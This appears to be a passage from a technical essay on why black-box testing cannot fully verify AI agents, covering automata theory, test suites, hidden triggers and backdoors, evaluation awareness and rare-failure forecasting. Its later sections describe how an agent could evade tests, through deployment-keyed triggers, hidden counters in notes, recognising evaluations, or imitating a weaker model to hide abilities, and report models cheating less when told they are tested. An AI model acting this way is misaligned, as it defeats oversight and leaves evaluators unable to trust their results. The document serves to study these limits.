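bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. Making the test twice as long costs the twin one more bit.

The construction works for every experiment of k steps, so choosing the inputs more cleverly doesn't help. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the same argument to show that no finite set of tests can prove a machine correct unless the tester assumes something about the faults the machine might have.

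The theorem shows that a twin exists, but not that one is likely to occur in practice. A tester may have good reasons to think that an agent doesn't contain such a counter, but those reasons have to come from knowing how the agent was built or trained.

### What a bound on the number of states gives

Suppose the tester knows that the agent has at most n states. If two such agents ever respond differently to the same inputs, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. To see why, group the states of the two agents, at most 2n in total, so that two states are in the same group exactly when they give the same outputs for every sequence of up to L inputs. Each time we increase L by 1, either some group splits or no group ever will again. There can't be more than 2n groups, so the splitting is over by L = 2n − 1.

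Three inputs are therefore enough to distinguish the file-deleting agent from any one other agent with two states. But the tester has to distinguish it from all such agents, and different agents may require different inputs.

Moore's Theorem 9 shows that a single experiment of finite length can do this. It assumes that the tester knows the number of states n, inputs m and outputs p, that the machine can get from any state to any other, and that no two of its states behave identically. In Moore's machines the output depends only on the state. There are pⁿ ways to assign outputs to the states and n^(nm) ways to choose where each input leads. Renaming the states changes nothing, so we divide by n!. The tester lists every candidate machine in each of its n possible current states, picks two entries that belong to different machines, and applies a sequence of fewer than 2n inputs that separates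 them. Each such test removes at least one entry. The total length is of the order of

n^(nm+2) pⁿ / n!

For 7 states, 10 inputs and 2 outputs, this is about 10⁵⁹ steps.

Even this experiment recovers only the machine's reduced form, which merges all states that respond identically to every future input. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) constructs the reduced form from responses alone and proves that it is unique except for the names of the states. Linear models leave much more ambiguity, because any invertible matrix T gives another valid description.

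Merging states can still lose information a person would want. For example, an agent might have separate states for "the user consented" and "an administrator gave the order", but if both lead to the same behaviour, the reduced form combines them. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found this to be a practical problem with machines extracted from game-playing networks. They instead simplified the unreduced machine in ways that kept the policy's main decision points.

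### The combination lock

The bound of 10⁵⁹ steps is far above what most machines need, but some machines need exponentially long experiments. Moore's example is a combination lock. Suppose a lock uses the digits 0 to 9 and opens when the right six are entered in a row. It needs seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to five, and one for being open. It outputs "locked" until it opens.

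To be certain of distinguishing this lock from one that never opens, a tester must try all one million six-digit sequences. A run of L digits contains L − 5 such sequences, so the experiment needs at least 1,000,005 digits. At one digit per second, that takes nearly 12 days. In general, a lock with n states and m inputs needs more than m^(n−1) steps. A lock with a 20-digit combination needs only 21 states, which fit in five bits, but testing it at the same rate would take about three trillion years.

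Adaptive testing doesn't help, because every wrong attempt produces the same output. The lock shows that a small bound on memory isn't enough to make testing feasible. As a twin, it needs much less memory than the counter, less than three bits, but it goes undetected only if the tester never enters its combination, whereas the counter goes undetected by every tester who stops by step k.

### Why one copy may not be enough

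A test can also destroy the information that the tester wants, because each input changes the machine's state. Moore's Theorem 1 is that this can make a machine's starting state impossible to determine, even if the tester knows the machine completely and any two of its states are distinguishable. His example has four states:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
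|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the machine starts in A. If the first input is 0, it moves to D, as it would have from C, so no later test can distinguish those two starting states. If the first input is 1, it moves to C, as it would have from B. The tester can therefore rule out B or C as the starting state, but not both. Calude and colleagues note that such machines have therefore been used as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

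A tester with two copies of the machine in the same state can identify that state by giving 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The next outputs are 1 and 0 from A, 0 and 0 from B, and 1 and 1 from C.

An evaluator can likewise copy an AI agent from a snapshot saved in the middle of a task, which is useful if asking a question changes what it is meant to measure. For example, asking an agent whether it noticed an error draws its attention to the error, so the same copy can't then show whether it would have reported the error unprompted. The evaluator can instead ask one copy and let another continue undisturbed. Copies also save time, since a thousand copies of the combination lock can try a thousand combinations at once.

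But Theorem 2 still applies when the tester has copies, because Moore proved it for experiments on any number of them. Every copy of the twin starts with its counter at the same value, so k only has to be the length of the longest run. Restarting can even reduce the memory the twin needs. It needs 20 extra bits to pass a single run of a million steps, but only 10 if the tester instead gives a thousand steps to each of a thousand copies. A snapshot taken after months of real work is better for the tester in this respect, because the copies start from whatever value the counter has reached by then.

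### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine without trying every candidate. The learner asks two kinds of question. In a membership question, it asks what the machine does after a given sequence of inputs. (The name comes from Angluin's original setting, where the learner asks whether a word belongs to a language.) In an equivalence question, it asks whether a proposed model is correct, and if it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence of inputs on which the model is wrong.

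We can run L* on the file-deleting agent. Write P for giving it permission, which it acknowledges with "OK", and R for requesting a deletion. The learner starts with an empty history and asks what the agent would do after P and after R. It then asks the same about histories that are one input longer:

| History | Response to P | Response to R |
|---|---|---|
| none | OK | refuses |
| P | OK | deletes |
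| R | OK | refuses |
| P, P | OK | deletes |
| P, R | OK | refuses |

The row for P differs from the row for the empty history, so P must lead to a second state. The row for R matches the empty history, so R leaves the agent in its first state. The learner therefore extends P with each input, and both new rows match rows it already has. Every input from every known state now leads to a known state, so the learner proposes a model with two states. After ten membership questions, it asks whether the model is correct, and the answer is yes.

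The method relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) sets out. By this theorem, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest machine exactly when no continuation distinguishes them. The table is much like a Hankel matrix, except that the learner counts distinct rows instead of calculating the rank. It has the same weakness as the matrix, because the learner compares rows only on the continuations in the table's columns.

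Suppose a second agent treats two permissions in a row as standing permission, and from then on deletes whatever anyone requests. Its table is the same as the one above, so only the equivalence question reveals the difference. The counterexample is P, P, R, R, where the model predicts that the agent will refuse the second request, but the agent deletes a second file. The learner adds a column for the response to the second of two requests. The row for P, P now has "deletes" in that column and the row for P has "refuses", so the learner correctly proposes a model with three states.

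Each counterexample adds at least one state to the learned model, so learning an agent with n states takes at most n equivalence questions (D'Souza, *Model Learning*, 2020). The number of membership questions is also modest. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that L* is correct.

L* requires a teacher who can answer equivalence questions, but a black box can only answer membership questions, so the tester has to look for counterexamples by trial. If the agent is Moore's million-step twin, L* will find the ordinary two-state model after ten questions, but the shortest counterexample to that model has 1,000,001 inputs.

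Engineers have met the same difficulty in ordinary software. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, studied a program that manages a printer's engine and has 77 possible inputs. Their learning tool built models well, but for some wrong models neither it nor any existing test method they tried could find a counterexample. After writing a better procedure for telling states apart, they obtained a model with 3,410 states from about 60 million queries. To confirm it, they constructed a second model from the program's source code and showed that the two were equivalent, a check that requires access to the program's internals.

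Small devices are much easier to model. D'Souza's examples include a smartcard reader for internet banking. A Lego robot pressed the reader's keys, and the learned model, which had only four states, revealed a security flaw.

### Testing with room for extra states

If the tester can bound the number of states, a finite set of tests can answer the equivalence question. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a way to construct such a set in the 1970s, now called the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) states that an implementation gives the same outputs as the model for all of the infinitely many input sequences if it passes every test in the set and has no more states than the model.

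The method can also allow for e extra states in the agent. Each test has three parts:

- a sequence that leads to one of the model's states
- any sequence of up to e + 1 inputs
- a sequence that shows which state the agent should now be in

The middle part is meant to find the extra states. If the agent has at most e states beyond those the first part reaches, e more inputs are enough to reach any of them, and one further input tests the transitions out of each.

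For the two-state model, the first part of each test is either empty or P, and the last part is R. If we assume no extra states and drop any test that is the beginning of another, three tests are enough: R, R; P, P, R; and P, R, R. The agent with standing permission passes all three. If we allow one extra state, there are six tests, including P, P, R, R, which this agent fails.

Two extra states require 12 tests, and ten require 3,072. The number doubles with each extra state because the agent has two inputs. According to the formula in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), each extra state multiplies the worst-case length of the test suite by the number of inputs. That factor is 77 for the printer program, and 100,000 if each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 counts as an input.

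*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box, and notes that the exponential growth is unavoidable. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can ever justify assuming only a few extra states. Adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states, so a single programming mistake might add thousands.

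They propose assuming instead that every state of the agent lies within k inputs of a state the tester knows how to reach. This allows for many more states, up to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 extra ones around each known state with ten inputs and k = 3. They prove that the W-method and several of its relatives already cover this larger class, so a suite designed to catch three extra states also catches all of these. The assumption suits ordinary bugs, which often lie a few steps from normal use, but it is less suited to a hidden lock. The open state of the six-digit lock is six inputs from the start, so k must be 6, and the suite again has at least a million tests.

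These methods assume that a correct agent gives exactly the output in the model. But a language model might output "I've deleted it" or "The file is gone", and the tester would want to accept both. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) adapts the W-method and its relatives to outputs that only have to be similar. The guarantee holds only if the last part of each test makes different states produce outputs too dissimilar to be confused.

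### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network has a state, much like a finite-state machine. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained such networks to recognise sequences accepted by randomly generated machines, then used the networks as the teacher for L*. For machines with 10 states and three input letters, most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random sequences, including sequences of 1,000 letters. The method recovered the original machine exactly in 36 of 54 experiments of various sizes.

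Feeding a sequence to the network answers a membership question. For equivalence questions, the method divides the possible values of the network's internal numbers into regions and treats each region as a state of a rough machine. It searches for sequences on which this machine and the L* model disagree, then runs the network on those sequences to see which is wrong.

Access to the networks' internals made the search much more effective than random sampling. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. Another network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. The search produced a model of it that was correct for parentheses nested up to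 eight deep, while the model from random sampling was correct only up to two. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted.

No finite-state machine can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, because doing so requires counting without limit. When L* was applied to this language, each counterexample extended its model by only one level of depth. If an agent's rule needs unlimited memory, or a lot of it, L* produces a series of larger and larger models, each correct up to some depth.

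Later research extended the approach to other networks. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) extracted machines from networks that play Atari games and found that the policies needed surprisingly few memory states and, in some games, made no significant use of memory. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies L* to transformers, but notes that answering equivalence questions about a neural network is generally intractable.

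### Automata from language-model agents

Researchers have recently started building finite-state machines from the logs of language-model agents. They usually replace each step with a label such as "search" or "edit", because otherwise almost every step would be unique.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, inferred finite-state machines from agents' runs in twelve public datasets, including coding, web navigation and customer service. The machines had between 7 and 43 states. They could follow nearly every step of held-out runs, but rejected at least 99.9 per cent of runs whose steps had been shuffled. Features based on the machines' states predicted which runs would fail, with a score of up to 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

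The method merges all histories that end with the same kind of step, so the number of states is always the number of labels plus one and does not measure the agents' memory. If the step labels for the agent with standing permission are "permission", "deletion" and "refusal", the extracted machine would show that a deletion sometimes follows another deletion, but not that this happens only after two permissions in a row.

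Cho and colleagues say they have not recovered the machine that generated the logs, because that is impossible from examples of behaviour alone. They also found that one machine built from the logs of four language models could follow every step of all four. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape these machines more than the language model does. If so, a good fit is weak evidence about any particular model's policy.

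The inferred model is also likely to omit rare behaviour. The method usually deletes a transition that occurs only once in the logs, and it cannot record one that never occurs. By the formula of Cho and colleagues, 693 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing all 51 transitions of one coding agent, if each occurs in at least one run in a hundred. If the rarest occurs in one run in a million, the formula gives about seven million runs.

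A method called Alergia can keep more of an agent's memory. It starts with a tree of all the recorded histories and merges two of them only if what follows them is statistically similar. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) applied it to an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 computers, with up to 20 turns per run, and used a language model to label the steps. The models for two of the computers had 57 and 41 states, which they condensed to 7 each for human readers. The 57-state model was based on at most 400 turns, or about seven per state, so many of its transition probabilities must be rough.

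The extracted machines still helped a much smaller language model, whose success rate rose from 1.7 to 38.3 per cent when it received one suggestion at a time from them. This shows that the machines contain good strategies for the task, but they could do so without including everything the original agent might do.

*Taxi* (2026) measures how much uncertainty about an agent's next behaviour remains under a finite-memory model. It sorts the steps of four agents that inspect code for vulnerabilities into 29 kinds of behaviour. Without any context, the uncertainty was about 4.2 bits. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, about the same as for a choice among ten equally likely options. Knowing the previous behaviour as well removed at most another 0.02 bits.

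The labels leave out what the agent read, so they don't establish that these agents remember only one step. An agent that finds a password in one file and uses it forty steps later is relying on memory, though the log may show only "read a file" and "ran a command". A small average gain can also hide a large effect in a few runs, as it can when researchers choose a model's order statistically.

In *Taxi*, Claude and DeepSeek tended to consult a tool for vulnerability patterns just before finishing, while the Gemini models rarely did. This difference is compatible with the finding that one machine fits four models, because agents can share the same possible transitions but use them at very different rates.

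### Is a bound on memory credible?

A language model without files or tools has finite memory because its context window is limited. The agent that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded had a window of about 128,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window that size holds about 2.1 million bits, which gives about 10^640,000 possible states. Many of these states may behave identically, but nobody knows how many, so the tester can't assume a smaller number. Moore's twin needs only 20 extra bits to pass a million-step test, and two tokens can hold 33 bits.

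Files make the bound even larger. A one-megabyte file of notes holds 8 million bits, and an agent with internet access has no fixed storage limit. Evaluators can read the notes, whereas they can't see inside a sealed machine, but the agent could hide a counter in something as ordinary as the number of blank lines.

An agent with enough memory for a counter may not have learned to use one. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained a language-model agent on tasks that required it to keep track of a hidden machine's state. The agent's success was limited by how long it had to keep count, rather than by the number of states or the size of the model. Within the available budget, one training method taught it the immediate task but not the counting. This is some evidence that long counters do not arise easily by accident. However, the agent wrote only one token at each step and could not reason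 in text, whereas an agent that keeps notes can count by writing down a number.

The same study calculates the best reward available to an agent that uses only the last m symbols. An agent that earns more must remember something from further back. Behaviour can thus establish a lower bound on an agent's memory but, as with other abilities, not an upper bound.

Since a bound is hard to establish by testing, the people who deploy an agent might impose one, for example by erasing its notes and restarting it from the same snapshot after every thousand steps. No internal counter can then get past a thousand, and evaluators can run tests as long as a real session. Theorem 2 no longer matters, because a session has no steps beyond the length of the test in which the twin could behave differently. The combination lock remains a problem, since evaluators still can't try every sequence of inputs within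 a session.

The restart must also cover everything the agent can change and later read. A coding agent could leave a comment in a shared project, then read it in the next session and continue the count. Even if the deployers prevent this, many agents can see today's date and could use it instead of a count.

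## Rare triggers and agents that recognise a test

A trigger is an input condition under which an agent behaves differently from usual. The trigger in Moore's twin machine was a count of steps, and in the combination lock it was a sequence of six digits. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so they usually draw a sample of inputs and count the agent's failures, often finding none.

### What a clean record shows

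Suppose the agent fails on a fraction ε of the inputs that the testers draw from, and they draw m of them independently. The chance that they see no failures is

(1 − ε)ᵐ

With m = 1,000 tests and a failure rate of ε = 0.003, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − ε)ᵐ, is about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. In general, after m tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/m. The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, because (1 − ε)ᵐ is close to e^(−mε), which equals 1/20 when mε is about 3.

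The same formula gives the number of tests needed to find a trigger. If a trigger occurs in one test in 1,000, it takes 1,000 tests on average to see it, but testers who stop at 1,000 have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. They need about 3,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and about 4,600 for a 99 per cent chance.

A bound of 3/m can be weak for an agent with many users. At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent means 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million tests without a failure.

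The tests must also be independent. A thousand prompts that reword the same fifty may give little more evidence than fifty tests, which only bound the failure rate at 6 per cent. The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If a self-driving car completes 1,000 test trips safely and only one of them was in snow, its failure rate on trips like those is probably below 0.3 per cent, but its failure rate in snow, where some owners drive every day, could be almost anything.

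### Rare in tests, common in use

Vishal Srivastava uses the snow example in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, which calculates how wrong a tester can be about such an agent. In the calculation, ε is the chance that a test input contains the trigger, δ is the chance that an input in real use does, and L is how much more harm the agent does on average when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

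The tester knows that the agent is one of two. The first is safe, and the second behaves identically except when the trigger is present. The tester draws m test inputs at random and estimates the agent's average harm in use. For at least one of the two agents, the expected error of this estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof imagines that a coin toss decides which agent the tester gets:

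1. In use, the average harm from the two agents differs by at least δL.
2. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests contains the trigger, and the second agent's record looks the same as the first's.
3. A tester who has to name the agent will therefore be wrong with probability at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is the chance that the coin chose the second agent and the trigger never came up.
4. Any estimate of the harm is also a guess about the agent, because it lies closer to one agent's true value than to the other's. When the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least half the difference, or δL/2.
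5. Multiplying the two gives the bound.

With ε = 0.001, m = 1,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the bound is 0.125 × 0.368, or about 0.046, compared with a true difference of 0.5. The bound is an average over all possible test results, including those in which the trigger appears and shows which agent is being tested, so a tester with a clean record is in a worse position than the average. If the two agents were equally likely at the start, there is still a 27 per cent chance that this is the second one, which would do harm on half of all inputs in use.

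The bound falls quickly once the number of tests is well above 1/ε. After 10,000 tests it is about 0.000006. But the tester doesn't know ε, and if the trigger occurs in only one test in a million, the bound after 10,000 tests is still 0.124.

### Why a random trigger hides little risk

Perhaps a tester could do better by sending any input at all and choosing each one in light of the earlier results. Srivastava proves a second bound for this case, in which the trigger inputs are scattered at random. Each new input then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however the tester chose it, so m tests find one with probability at most mε. The expected error is at least

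(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 tests, this is 0.000225. The bound for random sampling, with δ = 0.5 and the same number of tests, is about 500 times larger.

The second bound is so much weaker because a trigger placed at random makes up, on average, a share ε of any set of inputs, including those in real use. The hidden harm therefore averages only 0.001 per use. A trigger can hide a large risk only if it is common in deployment and rare in tests. Such a trigger could be snow, a date after the release, access to real bank accounts, or the absence of anything that looks like a test.

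Testers can therefore list the ways their tests differ from the expected use and vary those first. They still can't ignore randomly placed triggers if a single failure would be a disaster. If an agent is used ten million times a day, a trigger found in one input in a million would come up about ten times a day.

### Triggers that no efficient tester can find

With enough tests, random sampling finds any trigger that can occur in them, but a dishonest developer may be able to prevent this. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. A tester is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, which covers nearly everything people can do in practice.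 For some kinds of model, the result holds even if the tester can see the weights and the training data.

The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of computer security depends on them.

Srivastava proves a related result for a secret that is available in deployment but not to the tester. Every input in real use can then contain the trigger (δ = 1), yet an efficient tester can do almost no better than guess whether the agent is safe. The result fails if the tester can work out which inputs are triggers.

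### Being tested as an input

An agent can have a trigger connected to deployment even if its developer is honest. Its behaviour may depend on whether its situation looks like a test, and that hardly varies within a test suite.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action with probability b₀ when the situation doesn't look like a test and b₀ + b₁ when it does. If every trial looks like a test, the tests determine only the sum b₀ + b₁, as with the hundred harmful requests that all contained listed words. If the agent takes the harmful action in 2 per cent of tests, b₀ could be 2 per cent and b₁ zero, or b₀ could be 40 per cent and b₁ −38 percentage points. In real use that doesn't look like a test, the agent would take the action 2 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

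To distinguish b₀ from b₁, the tester needs a trial that the agent doesn't recognise as a test, but the tester may have no reliable way to check this.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal statistically related to whether it is being tested, so an agent can be evaluation-aware without having any concept of a test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent avoids lava, another follows guardrails, and a third takes a shortcut through the lava whenever the guardrails are missing. All three look equally safe in the tests, and testing them on another 1,000 layouts with guardrails wouldn't distinguish them.

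Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes the agent's behaviour only in a finite set of histories.
- The candidate policies can depend on signals that a test is going on.
- Two of the candidates behave identically in every history that the tests can produce, but differently in others.

Those tests therefore cannot distinguish the two candidates. The probability of any record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the agent's actions. These probabilities are the same for both candidates, so each possible record is equally likely under either.

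The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that the two policies behave identically wherever they are tested. Given that assumption, tests can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, but also showed that such policies can exist by fine-tuning a small Llama model to comply when it saw explicit signs of evaluation and behave differently without them. How often ordinary training produces such policies is an empirical question.

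A more practical result limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's inputs carry about which setting it is in, measured so that certainty counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two settings are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the inputs let the agent guess the setting correctly 60 per cent of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. At 51 per cent, V is at most 0.02. If the agent can always tell the setting, the bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing.

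Realistic tests can expose an agent that tries to behave well only when tested, because it will sometimes mistake a test for real use. An agent that took a harmful action whenever it guessed "real use", and was right 60 per cent of the time, would take that action in 40 per cent of tests. But weak signals add up over a long task. If 25 independent signals are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 signals this rises to 98 per cent. A simulated office might therefore need to get many small details right.

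### Imitating a weaker model

An agent that recognises a test could also hide an ability by answering as a less capable agent would. Mahran proves that if the imitation is exact, nobody can detect it from behaviour. Harder questions or a sharper judge can't help, because the replies are identical. The theorem, which again assumes that no state passes between tests, shows that an exact imitation exists whenever the stronger agent distinguishes every pair of inputs that the weaker one distinguishes. But the stronger agent might be unable to compute that imitation.

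To imitate another agent exactly, an agent has to reproduce its mistakes as well as its score. Suppose a weak model answers the 60 easiest of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 40 wrong. A strong model that aims for the same score by choosing 60 questions at random to answer correctly will miss about 20 of the 50 easiest, while the weak model misses none of them. A tester who knows how weak models usually fail would notice the difference.

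Even then, the tester has shown only that the model isn't the weak model it resembles. Mahran points out that for any pattern of answers, there is some agent with nothing to hide that would give the same ones. To count an odd pattern as evidence of concealment, the tester has to assume something about the mistakes that honest weak models make.

Detectors of hidden ability can also wrongly flag honest models. Mahran considers a detector that flags any model that fails to distinguish inputs the evaluator can distinguish. With exhaustive testing, it flags every honest model that is weaker in this way. It never flags a stronger model that successfully presents itself as the evaluator's equal. The detector might catch many models that hide their abilities imperfectly, so testing it only on those could make it look effective. A fair trial also has to include honest weak models.

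An evaluator does better with a source of evidence that the agent can't influence. Mahran proves that if the evaluator checks several sources for consistency and the agent controls only one of them, the agent can hide only what all the other sources miss. For example, an agent might write that it was unable to open a file, but the evaluator can see from a system log that the file was opened.

### How often models recognise tests

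Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so evaluators can count how often it mentions the possibility of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour have weakened. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

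The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology) gives some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in how useful GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is to monitors.

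Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For instance, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a statement that its scenario was probably fictional.

Such counts may miss many cases, because models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. According to Ifeng Technology, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recognising a test is presumably much easier than solving such problems.

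The counts also don't measure b₁, the effect of test recognition on behaviour. A model might consider the possibility of a test in 96 per cent of runs and act the same way in all of them. Measuring the effect requires varying the input.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a single sentence. The experiment used an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and the added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results very tentative. If they hold up, a tester who always included that sentence would greatly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without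 it. The figure of 34 per cent isn't necessarily the rate in real use either, since the model may sometimes have recognised the environment as a test without the extra line.

Learning the rate of a behaviour in real use requires observing real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in production, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six behaved worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, although one might expect agents to behave better in tests.

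Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. So the missing input seems to have more than two values, since it depends on what the agent thinks the evaluation is for. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

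Hsu and Arnesen's production data make it possible to compare the models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in production, which test data alone do not allow. However, such data exist only after deployment, and the researchers have to judge which production decisions are comparable to those in the tests. If the production decisions were easier, the models would do better there for that reason alone. A behaviour too rare to appear in the production sample would also remain unmeasured.

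### Are these worst cases realistic?

The theorems in this section cover the worst case, where the agent's policy can be any function. Real models come from training, which produces some functions far more readily than others. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce triggers that are scattered at random over all possible inputs or protected by cryptography.

Kaneko (2026) proves part of this objection in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The theorem covers an attacker who plants a trigger only by adding labelled examples to the training data. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could recover the same rule by running the same training procedure. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion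 parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was of a kind thought infeasible to learn.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, which concerns a developer with more control over training than the labels provide. It suggests that triggers that arise by accident from ordinary data are unlikely to be cryptographically hard to learn. But Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and a set of inputs labelled as triggers or not. A tester who has never seen the trigger has no such set, and the theorem doesn't show how to get one, so a trigger that is easy to learn from examples can still be very hard to find.

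The objection is weakest against test recognition. Signs of a test are easy to learn, common in tests and mostly absent from real use, and this combination makes the bound for random sampling large. Measurements from AISI and others show that current models already detect these signs. This matters even if a model has no hidden goal, because an agent that learned to follow guardrails would fail in the same way. It is much less clear how often seriously harmful behaviour depends on such signs, and the cheating experiment with Fable 5.2 provides only a little evidence.

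The theorem on analytic systems makes it possible to predict untested behaviour when the system has an idealized kind of regularity and the measurements are exact. A rougher kind of regularity may be enough to predict some failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A prompt that has never made a model fail may still have a small probability of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt, or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful reply from the model's token probabilities. Even when a test produces no failures, these estimates can show which prompts were most likely to cause one.

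Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability, p, in a much larger set of prompts. They found that −ln p for the worst prompts tends to follow a power law, which means that it shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a tester has measured the first two rows below. The factor is 6.9/9.2 = 0.75, and repeating it gives the other rows:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | p for the worst prompt |
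|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.05 |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test rather than to two points. Their main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used a test of 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the single worst prompt, the figure was 72 per cent. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for safety, and the method did so 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

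Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.0001 probability of producing a harmful reply, we should expect about ten such replies, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent. Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful reply.

The forecasts depend on the tail being smooth, so that the worst prompts in the test and the far worse prompts in a larger set lie on the same line. This is plausible when failures come in degrees, as with requests that are more or less persuasive, but wrong for a trigger that changes the agent's behaviour abruptly. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the forecast for a million prompts will be 0.05 whether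 or not the phrase exists. But a million prompts have a 63 per cent chance of including the phrase, in which case the true value is 1.

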